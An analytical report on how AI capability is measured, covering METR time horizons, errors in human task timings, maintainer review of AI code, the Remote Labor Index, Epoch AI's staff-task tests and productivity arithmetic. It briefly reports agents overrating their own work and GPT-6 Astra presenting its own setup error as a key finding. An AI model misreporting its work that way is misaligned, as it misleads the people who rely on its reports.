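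His complaint about public solutions matters little for most models. METR has published the instructions and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks and asked developers not to train on them. Leaving those tasks out changes most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, sometimes upwards. The exception is Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon falls from 12 hours to 7.2. Almost all of that drop comes from five long machine learning tasks known as RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of them, which Claude Opus 4.5 had never done.

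Barry suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can move the result, which seems the most likely explanation. He also points out that the model does unusually well in general at tasks of this type, which involve making a program faster or more accurate. Contamination is also possible. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench material, but those checks were simple.

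Witkin is right that METR's error bars leave out errors in the human times, and those errors are large. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of the true task length, and 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of four. ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included, and the intervals widened by only 14%, because the small number of tasks had already made them very wide.

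Random error in the task times also pushes the longest horizons up, because the tasks with the longest recorded times tend to include ones that somebody overestimated. Barry's rough correction cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third, but he could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The correction hardly changed the horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5.

A shared bias would be worse than random error, because timing more people wouldn't average it out. ErnestScribbler calculates that if everyone METR timed was unusually slow, or everyone was unusually fast, by about as much as individuals differ from each other, all the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

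### What it would take to bend the trend

Kwa's defence of the slope holds if the human times are all wrong by the same factor. If every task length is five times too long, GPT-4's time horizon drops from 4 minutes to 48 seconds and Claude Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to 2.4 hours, but the ratio between them is still 180, so the doubling time doesn't change. The 5-to-18-fold gap between maintainers and contractors is Witkin's strongest point about the level, but it affects the trend only if the gap is wider for long tasks than for short ones.

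Witkin argues that it is. This is plausible, because nobody can add much time to a ten-second lookup, while a contractor paid by the hour and new to the code could spend extra days on a large project. The two models just mentioned came out about 35 months apart, so the effect of such an error is easy to calculate.

| Error in long tasks relative to short ones | Growth from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 | Doubling time |
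|---|---|---|
| Too short by a factor of 2 | 360-fold | 4.1 months |
| None | 180-fold | 4.7 months |
| Too long by a factor of 2.3 | 78-fold | 5.6 months |
| Too long by a factor of 5 | 36-fold | 6.8 months |
| Too long by a factor of 18 | 10-fold | 10.5 months |

The last row shows the worst case for METR, in which the short tasks are timed perfectly and the time estimates for the long tasks are too high by the largest gap that METR found between contractors and maintainers. The horizon would still have grown tenfold in under three years. Correcting an error of this kind could reduce the growth rate from very fast to fast, and would delay many forecasts by years, but it couldn't eliminate the growth.

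The reanalyses mostly support Kwa. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. Moss used a different statistical model and estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a range of 3.7 to 5.1. His agreement with METR is limited support, because he took METR's human times as correct and would have reproduced any error in them. All of these analysts used METR's tasks, so none could check whether other software tasks would give the same doubling time.

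ErnestScribbler describes one bias that could change the doubling time but can't be tested with METR's public data. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, or only the strongest succeeded at them, their quick times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and METR would be underestimating the growth in time horizons. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

Errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks are a more serious problem. Kwa relays a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025 if its estimates of these lengths are systematically wrong. Older models fail nearly all the long tasks whatever their exact length, so such an error would change only the time horizons of the latest models. The long-run doubling time of about seven months is therefore fairly safe, while the recent figures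 of 4.3 and 3.6 months, which the boldest forecasts depend on, are the most exposed to error.

The shape of the trend is even less certain. Moss fitted four kinds of growth curve to the data, and all four matched the past about equally well. If growth stays exponential, his model predicts a one-month horizon around September 2028 and a 125-year horizon, his possible threshold for fully automated coding, in mid-2032. If growth is quadratic, and so accelerating, the dates are November 2027 and December 2029. One of the other curves levels off and almost never reaches either horizon. Kwa replied that METR's older data, back to 2019, favour something close to a straight line, but Moss refitted the models with those data and still couldn't tell which was best.

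Better data on the long tasks would improve at least the estimate of the recent trend. In Time Horizon 1.1, 26 of the long tasks had only an estimate of how long they take a person. Timing one person on each would take at least 208 hours of skilled work, and considerably more if some attempts failed.

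## Whether long benchmark tasks resemble real, unsupervised work

A 16-hour time horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person 16 hours. It doesn't mean that the model works alone for 16 hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and look fewer things up, so a 16-hour task might take an agent three or four hours. A long run doesn't imply a long horizon either. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem took 88 hours, but that isn't an estimate of how long people would need.

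METR has never claimed that a model with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours could do half of the 16-hour jobs in an office. In its March 2025 announcement, when the best agents had horizons of about an hour, METR wrote that they could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance. METR and the skeptics therefore agree that office work is harder for AI than test tasks of the same length, but they disagree about how much harder it is and whether the gap is closing.

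### What benchmark tasks leave out

Suppose a programmer has to make an online shop's payment page faster. A benchmark version would include a copy of the code, a written target and a script that measures the speed. At work, the programmer might have to ask a colleague why the page contacts an old server, and another team might be changing the same code at the same time. A mistake could lose the shop orders. The manager might also reject a faster page if nobody else could maintain it.

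METR's tasks mostly lack the conditions of real work. The agent works alone, its environment doesn't change unless the agent changes it, mistakes rarely have serious consequences, and a program scores the result. Most benchmarks have the same limits, and the newsletter Understanding AI describes these limits as a deeper problem than METR's shortage of very hard tasks.

Missing context may be the most common difference. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own emails when most emails take less than an hour and the best models had hour-long time horizons. The article considers some emails its author had received. To answer one about a job, an AI would need to know whether the author wanted the job and when they were free. To answer another, it would need to know what two people had said in an earlier conversation. Giving an AI access to a calendar is easy, but recording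 everyone's conversations would create serious privacy and security problems.

A model may have the ability to do a job but lack the necessary information, and an employer can't hand over the job until somebody does the work of supplying that information. The same problem limits how far a large job can be split into small ones. Epoch AI points out that if splitting took no work, a machine that could do every one-second task could run the whole economy, which is absurd because each piece depends on knowledge of the others.

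### METR's messiness scores

METR tested the effect of some of these differences in its original 2025 paper. It listed 16 features that make real work messier than a typical benchmark task, such as an environment that changes during the work or results that a program can't fully score, and gave each of its longer tasks one point for every feature the task had. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

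Agents did worse on messier tasks even after METR controlled for task length. Their success rate fell by roughly eight percentage points for each extra point of messiness. No model tested at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks.

But the models were improving at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks, and METR saw no sign that progress on the messier half had stalled. This is good evidence against the view that AI was improving only at tidy exercises, but weaker evidence about ordinary jobs, because even the messier half was fairly clean. If each messiness point lowered the success rate by eight percentage points, a job that scored 12 would have a success rate about 70 points below that of an average task in the suite. Few models in early 2025 succeeded on the average task even 70% of the time, so the relationship must stop holding somewhere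 between METR's messiest task and a research paper, and the data can't show where.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

Automatic tests can check whether software works, but they can't easily check whether other programmers will be able to understand and maintain it. Holistic scoring means judging whether the work is usable as a whole.

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but when the researchers read the code, they found none of it ready to use as it stood. The agent had often written too few tests, ignored the project's formatting rules or produced poor-quality code. The researchers estimated that the code that passed needed about 26 more minutes of work on average, roughly a third of the time a person took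 to do the whole task.

The score fell from 38% to zero, although the agent had done much of the work in the successful cases. The zero matters to someone who wants to publish an agent's code without reading it, but the 26 minutes matter more to a programmer who expects to tidy up the code. Both figures are imprecise because they come from only 18 tasks and one model.

In a larger study, four experienced maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by AI, according to The Decoder. METR (2026) found that the maintainers would not have added about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests to the official versions of their projects. Their approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score, daily.dev reports. They objected to poor quality, but also to changes that broke other code or failed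 to do the main thing requested.

Maintainers are inconsistent and sometimes reject good work, so METR also had them review changes written by people and used the results to adjust the AI's score. For instance, if maintainers approve 75% of the human changes, a 30% approval rate for the AI's changes counts as 40%. The finding that about half of the AI's changes would be rejected already includes this adjustment.

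The agents in the study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor whose change is rejected usually gets comments and tries again. For this reason, METR does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on what agents can do. OpenAI found in its audits that automatic tests also make the opposite mistake, rejecting some good repairs that a maintainer might accept.

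In October 2026, Cognition, a company that makes coding tools, launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified in June. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much stricter maintainers are than tests, but FrontierCode 2.0 leaves much more room for improvement.

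Holistic scoring can change a model's time horizon much more than it changes its percentage score. If maintainers rejected half of all passing work regardless of task length, a model that passed every test would have a 50% chance of acceptance, and a model that failed even a few short tasks would have no 50% time horizon. If maintainers instead accepted most passing work, the second model's horizon would be hours long. Halving a model's time horizon would therefore be the wrong way to correct for unusable code.

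The merge study also gives some reason to doubt the trend. According to daily.dev, the maintainers' approval rate may have risen more slowly than the automatic score, though this finding is weaker than the one about the level. If so, part of the progress on SWE-bench Verified was in passing tests rather than in writing code that maintainers would approve.

### Time horizons in other fields

Software is a small part of the economy. Epoch AI cites an estimate that people could do about 35% of the tasks in the US economy remotely, and far fewer of them involve writing software. To show how misleading a single field can be, it also cites a speculative estimate by its researcher Tamay Besiroglu that computers of the early 1990s already had time horizons of hours or days in chess. Such horizons would not have implied that computers were about to take over office work.

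The comparison with chess has a weakness, since a chess program can only play chess, while today's models write software, answer medical questions and operate a browser. But the same model can be far better at one of these tasks than at another, and METR measured the difference.

In 2025 METR applied its method to existing benchmarks in other fields and found a 40-to-100-fold gap in time horizons between software tasks and tasks that require looking at a screen. Time horizons in the other fields were also growing exponentially, mostly at rates similar to software or faster, though self-driving cars improved much more slowly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

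If two fields improve at the same rate, a gap of this size means that one trails the other by a fixed time. A 40-fold gap is about 5.3 doublings and a 100-fold gap about 6.6. Screen tasks would therefore reach the current software horizon in roughly three to four years if the doubling time is seven months, or in 19 months to two years if it is 3.6 months.

Later results on screen tasks fit a delay better than a permanent limit. In spring 2025, Epoch AI reported that people completed about 73% of the tasks in the first version of OSWorld, typically in less than two minutes each, while the best AI system completed a little over 40%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the successor, OSWorld 2.0. The two versions contain different tasks, so the scores can't be used to calculate a growth rate, but they do show that AI could become useful within 18 months in a field where its progress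 had looked hopelessly behind its progress in software.

Progress at operating a computer is weak evidence of progress in fields where nobody has a good way to measure success. METR's method requires tasks that someone can mark as passed or failed, and most of the benchmarks available to METR from other fields could be scored by a computer.

### Tasks that call for judgement

METR's November 2026 update tried to fill this gap. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Kinniment and colleagues also added open-ended AI research tasks, whose results people have to judge.

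One task was to design a new evaluation that METR could use in its own research. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff graded the designs and found none useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Marcus and Davis would expect this result because no program can check whether an evaluation is worth running. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

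Still, METR rated recent models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". This rating and the finding that no design was useful can both be true, because a design can be competent without being worth an organisation's time, as many proposals from human researchers are.

The improvement counts against the strongest version of Marcus and Davis's argument, in which AI gets better only at work that a computer can check, but it doesn't show that judgement is improving as fast as programming. Two grades a year apart show the direction of change but not its speed, and the graders came from one organisation with demanding standards for this job. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that tasks of this kind "are much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Faisal adds that METR had only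 a few such tasks, and that most human times in the new suite are estimates. The working-week figure therefore has the same weakness as the earlier estimates for long tasks.

### Time horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam compares horizons on benchmarks with horizons on the work that AI companies' staff give to their agents. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those for work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those for work at Google. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114. Faisal puts the companies' horizons at about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI.

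Naam takes Google's figure from the company's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI figure comes from that company's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how its researchers use coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes some of the results. Agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

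OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, so Naam is right that there is a gap. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the figures he compares differ in other ways besides task realism.

The benchmark figures are converted index scores, not METR's own measurements, but this seems to make little difference. Naam's figures imply an OpenAI horizon of 12 to 16 minutes, depending on the comparison, and 33 times that is about seven to nine hours. METR's update gives GPT-6 Astra a horizon of a working week. If that is a 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is about a quarter as long, as METR originally estimated for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the 80% horizon would be about 10 hours. The conversion may therefore be slightly too low.

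Naam also gives much larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, using an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available from any company on 1 September. These are less informative than the ratios of 33 and 41, for which Naam matched the models, because a company's staff may not be using the world's best model.

Using an 80% success rate makes a larger difference. If agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon is probably a little over two hours. That is about eight times their 16-minute horizon at 80%, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon on METR's tasks was about four times its 80% horizon. Agents inside OpenAI evidently fail a surprising number of short tasks but also complete many long ones. If the benchmark horizons also drop fourfold between 50% and 80% success, the gap is about 16-fold at 50%, compared with 33-fold at 80%. This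 estimate is rough because it assumes that one smooth curve describes all of OpenAI's tasks.

Agents may fail some short tasks because the tasks are impossible, an objection that Naam lists among those he has received. An employee may ask an agent to find a fault that doesn't exist, or to edit a file that it has no permission to open. Benchmark makers try to remove such tasks. The table shows how impossible tasks affect a model with a 10-hour horizon on possible tasks, again assuming that the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

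| Share of impossible tasks | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 10% | 8 hours | 75 minutes |
| 15% | 7 hours | 38 minutes |
| 19% | 6.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 20% | 6 hours | none |

If a fifth of tasks are impossible, the 50% horizon falls by 40% and the 80% horizon disappears. It would be surprising if that many tasks at OpenAI were truly impossible, but tasks with missing information or unclear instructions have the same effect if the agent never gets them right. These failures are partly the agent's fault, because a good employee would notice the problem and ask.

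That may explain how OpenAI can report such short horizons and also describe its agents as capable of much longer work. In September, OpenAI announced in an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A researcher who picks a suitable task, explains it properly and checks the result can get days of work from an agent that few people would trust to work alone for half an hour.

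Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly concludes that AI has automated some parts of AI research, but that people remain involved and the process has not significantly accelerated from end to end.

### Whether the gap is growing

A forecast depends more on whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing than on how large it is. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work would reach any given horizon about 18 months after the benchmarks if horizons double every 3.6 months, or about three years after them if they double every seven. Ignoring that delay would be a serious error in a forecast for 2027 but would matter much less in one for 2040.

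Naam argues that the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied, and Faisal reports that Naam estimates the gap has roughly tripled since June. Part of that increase must come from the forecasts Naam chose, which must have risen faster than METR's own trend. METR's trend doubles every 3.6 months, so it grows by a factor of between 2 and 2.6 in four or five months. The gap to that trend would not have tripled even if OpenAI's internal horizon had not grown at all.

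The slow growth inside OpenAI may mean that the models improved less on real work than on benchmarks, as Naam believes, or that employees gave them harder work. For example, a researcher might have trusted an agent only with a routine two-hour job in June, but by October have given it a two-hour job that a colleague had tried and failed to do. Both count as two-hour tasks, so the measured horizon could stay the same while the agent became much more capable.

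OpenAI's September report partly supports this second explanation because it describes agents handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. But more complex tasks are often longer, and time horizons already account for length, so the explanation works only if tasks of the same length became harder.

The way employees choose tasks can also make agents look better than they are. People rarely give an agent a job they expect it to fail at, so the tasks in OpenAI's records are probably easier for AI than the rest of its researchers' work. The time horizon for all of the researchers' work could be shorter than 16 minutes.

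OpenAI could tell these explanations apart by keeping a random sample of the tasks its employees assigned in June, with their files and instructions, and giving them to each later model. Maintainers or researchers would have to grade the results without knowing which model produced them. If success on the June tasks rose quickly while the reported horizon barely increased, harder assignments would be the likely cause of the slow growth in the horizon. If success on the June tasks also rose slowly, Naam would be right that benchmarks had exaggerated the recent pace of improvement in this kind of work.

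## Tests built from paid work

The tasks in OpenAI's records of its researchers' work are realistic, but outsiders can't inspect them or grade the results. Another way to check whether test scores carry over to work is to give AI agents jobs that clients have already paid for and have people judge the results.

Skeptics like tests built from paid work because no program can grade them, which makes them harder to train for. Evaluators became interested in them because automatic benchmarks kept saturating while AI's effect on the economy seemed to grow more slowly. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly, judging AI's attempts subjectively, and repeating the exercise as models improve. When he tried this with tasks from his own job in February 2026, AI failed all of them.

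### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects, in October 2025. To collect the projects, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They left out physical work, work that takes a long time to show results, and work that involves dealing with a client or a team. They also left out anything that judges couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as programs that run on a server.

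The researchers then hired 358 experienced freelancers, who sold them samples of past work for an average of $41 each. This produced 550 projects. After removing unsuitable ones and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240 in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. All but ten of the 240 are private.

Each project consists of a written brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the finished work. In one, the freelancer had to produce a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations, based on photographs. The freelancers reported that the projects took a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. The median price was $200 and the mean was about $600.

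An agent receives the brief and the files and works alone. Three people then independently judge whether its work fulfils the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy one and still look unprofessional.

The automation rate is the share of these projects on which the AI matched the professional, with no comments from the client along the way. This can differ from the share of the hours the AI could work or the money it could earn. Manus, the best agent in October 2025, passed on 2.5% of the projects, but those were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

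Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but almost every project failed, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of the projects would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers expect agreement to fall as AI's work improves. Judges spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each decision, which may be too little to find a hidden fault in a week's work.

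A non-expert could have spotted most of the early failures. Agents delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, or drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. Scale AI concluded at the time that the data did not support fears of imminent, widespread automation.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The scores up to July 2026 in this table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the original paper. Later scores come from the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The number of projects is calculated from the percentages.

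| Model | Published | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
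| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Early reports gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. Even if the model had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%.

With 240 projects, chance could move a score of 41.3% by about six percentage points in either direction. Claude Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be due to chance. The three models between 17.9% and 21.3% are too close to rank.

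Anthropic's table omits the scaffold, the budget and who judged the work, and refers readers to the model's system card for the methods. Scale AI probably judged this run, since it runs the index's human evaluations and most of the projects are private.

### Better models or better conditions

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had only one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and, when a task needed it, a powerful graphics processor. It ran the models in Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds the models' developers offer to programmers, and added a tool for operating the screen.

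The Center for AI Safety also added what it calls a worker-critic loop. A second agent opens the files, checks them against the brief as a demanding client would, and sends the work back until it passes or the budget runs out. The Center found this especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

The July results don't include an older model under the new conditions, so nobody can say exactly how much of the rise came from the models. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%, even though it already had a much longer time limit and more software. The score then doubled between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, when both the model and the conditions changed. Unless the newer model was worse, the new conditions can account for at most that doubling.

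Claude Fable 5 then scored almost twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8 in the same scaffold. Its budget was $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8, but it also cost more per word, and the Center for AI Safety set both budgets so that most projects would finish. Most of that second doubling therefore probably came from the model rather than the larger budget.

The jump from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 looks even more like an improvement in the model, if Anthropic's two figures come from the same set-up. The newer model costs 20% less per word, so the same budget would buy 25% more text, which seems far too little to turn 43 successes into 99. The table also labels the newer model's score "high effort", while unlabeled scores come from each model's highest setting.

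If Claude Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project, each acceptable result would have cost the client about $950, well above the average price of the freelancers' work. At a 41.3% success rate, the cost would be about $360. Many runs cost less than the limit, but the client also has to check which results are acceptable.

### Why people still have to judge the work

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The center adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for four older models matched the 3.3% found by human judges, then tried it on two newer models.

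| Model | Human judges | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

With other reasonable adjustments, the AI judge overrated the two models by factors of about 3 and 2.5. One project shows how this can happen. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still bad at operating professional software.

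The worker-critic loop may be a second cause. If the work has already been revised until an AI critic approved it, another AI is likely to approve it too.

The Center for AI Safety considers the AI judge useful for tracking relative progress because it ranked the models in nearly the right order. That seems too generous. Human judges gave Claude Opus 4.8 a pass rate 2.5 times that of the older models, but the AI judge put the ratio at about six. A benchmark that relied on this judge would have exaggerated how fast pass rates were rising, as well as the pass rates themselves.

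An AI judge of this kind probably did not produce Anthropic's scores. Dividing Claude Fable 5.1's 17.9% by 2.5 would give it a true rate of about 7%, less than half that of the model it replaced.

### Longer projects were not harder

The Center for AI Safety used the freelancers' hours to look for a time horizon on these projects and found none. For the models it tested in July, the pass rate stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. METR's curve only works if success falls with length, so fitting it to these results would produce a meaningless number.

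The work that is hard for AI seems to differ from the work that is hard for people. A skilled professional can transcribe a piece of music or try out a video game fairly quickly, and the models couldn't do either. But they took only minutes to finish some illustration and coding jobs that would take a person hours.

This supports Marcus and Davis's doubts about hours as a measure of difficulty, at least across different kinds of work. It doesn't contradict METR's finding for software. Length might still matter within a single field, such as animation, without showing up in the overall results if the longest projects in the index happen to be of kinds that suit AI. The July data include only 15 to 38 successes per model, too few to check each field separately. But extending METR's trend line from software to all remote work assumes a relationship that didn't appear in the broadest test of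 such work.

### Epoch AI tests models on its own jobs

Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work are smaller, but the staff know exactly what a good result looks like. The tasks ranged from graphic design to data centre research, and each model had its own workspace and Google account, as Mantell and Stewart describe. In October 2026 the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would use to judge an employee.

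Hong and colleagues still count a 65% score as a failed task, because Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. Somebody would have to find and correct each mistake. The missing items can also be the important ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, which would have misled anyone who trusted the report, however many other items the report satisfied.

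A simplified calculation shows how far 65% can be from a finished job. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real requirements aren't independent, so the true figures will differ. But the pattern helps explain how models could improve for years with little effect on employment, and why a pass rate might then climb suddenly. Something like this may have happened on the Remote Labor Index. When Mazeika and colleagues had judges compare AI agents with each other in 2025, the newer models generally did better, even though nearly all their work still failed.

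Claude Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch AI now partly automates that step and has removed it from the test. This makes the remaining test harder. If an organisation keeps removing tasks that AI has learned, the AI scores it reports could stay at 65% for years while its staff do less and less of the work.

In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the employee standard. Those two were also at the top of Epoch AI's index of general capability. The same month, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had more than doubled its predecessor's score on freelance work. Both results are plausible, because matching one freelancer's work on two projects in five is a much lower standard than reliably satisfying an employer.

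### GDPval and Agents' Last Exam

OpenAI's GDPval covers office work more broadly. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations, from account managers to private investigators, and a typical task takes a professional about a day. Other experts compare the AI's work with a human version. GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score in February 2026, 74%, with wins in 60% of these comparisons and ties in 14%.

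The standard version of GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval but only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests use realistic professional work and human judges, but GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks, while the index consists mostly of visual and audio projects. A headline about AI's performance on "real work" therefore means little unless readers know what kind of work was tested.

Agents' Last Exam also covers many professions, and its makers add new tasks as agents improve. Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 running in Codex, the best combination at launch, passed 26.2% of the tasks. Agents passed almost none of the hardest tasks. Newer models have probably beaten both this score and the one on GDPval.

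Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that both tests are wrong to choose their fields by share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. They think a test of the best models should concentrate on fields where AI will matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. That makes sense for deciding which model to buy, but a test that excludes work because AI is less useful there would bring back the selection problem when estimating how much of the economy AI can automate.

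### Projects are only part of a job

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham argued that even a perfect score on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI could replace a profession, because the tasks are too self-contained. The agent receives everything it needs in one message and delivers its work once, so it never has to find missing context or ask a client what they want.

Brand and Burnham expect models that score highly to change professions the way coding agents have changed programming. People would spend less time producing the work and more time planning, delegating and checking it. Productivity trials are needed to test whether that makes them faster.

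Brand and Burnham's argument applies better to an employed architect than to a freelancer who sells floor plans from a written brief. They acknowledge that freelance projects come with less context, so for some freelancers the index may be close to the actual job, though it still omits the conversations in which a client changes their mind.

### Progress on work a computer can't mark

The index's rapid rise is strong evidence against the claim that AI improves only at tasks a computer can check. No program decided whether a ring design or an advertisement was good enough, and the number of projects that passed rose from 6 to 99 in about 13 months.

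A skeptic could reply that a computer can check parts of this work, such as whether a file opens, whether a video is the right length and whether every item in the brief is present. In the 2025 tests, 17.6% of the deliverables had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete, while judges complained of poor quality in 45.6%. An agent that stopped making the first two kinds of mistake might have passed many more projects without any improvement in taste. Some of the incomplete work would presumably have been poor even if finished, so this can't be the whole explanation.

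In the Center for AI Safety's examples, Claude Fable 5 designed a much better ring than earlier models did and made smoother animations, although a client would still have rejected both.

Developers can also train models for this kind of work without an automatic way to check the results. If samples of past projects cost $41 each, a company could buy 10,000 for about $400,000 and pay people to grade its model's attempts. High scores might then reflect practice on similar projects rather than a general improvement in judgement.

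## Field studies of what AI does to productivity

Tests such as the Remote Labor Index measure what an AI delivers by itself. Most people who use AI at work still do the job themselves with its help, and a pass rate doesn't measure how much that help is worth. Researchers therefore use field studies to estimate uplift, which is the change in a person's speed or output that comes from access to AI. These studies compare people doing their ordinary work with and without AI.

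Field studies measure the user's time, which benchmarks leave out. This includes the time spent explaining the task to the AI, waiting for a reply, reading it and correcting it, as well as the time spent on parts of the job done without AI.

### How a fast AI can save little time

Suppose a programmer normally takes 30 minutes to find the cause of a fault and agree on a solution with colleagues, then 30 minutes to write the code. An AI can write the code in 2 minutes, 15 times as fast, but the programmer also spends 8 minutes describing the job and 12 minutes checking and tidying the result. The whole task then takes 52 minutes instead of 60, a saving of 13%.

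If one attempt in three is so bad that the programmer throws it away and writes the code by hand, each of those tasks takes 82 minutes, and the average across all tasks rises to 62. The programmer would then be faster without the AI, even though it succeeds two times in three.

If *h* is the time the AI's part takes by hand, *o* is the time a person spends prompting, waiting and checking, and *p* is the chance of a usable result, AI saves time on average only if

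*p* × *h* > *o*

In the example, *p* has to exceed 22/30, or 73%. A model that went from 50% to 70% would score much higher on a benchmark but still slow this programmer down, while one that reached 90% would save five minutes per task. The overhead *o* also shrinks if the programmer does something else while the AI works. But even if the AI produced flawless code instantly, it would save only 30 minutes of the hour.

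### METR's trial of experienced developers

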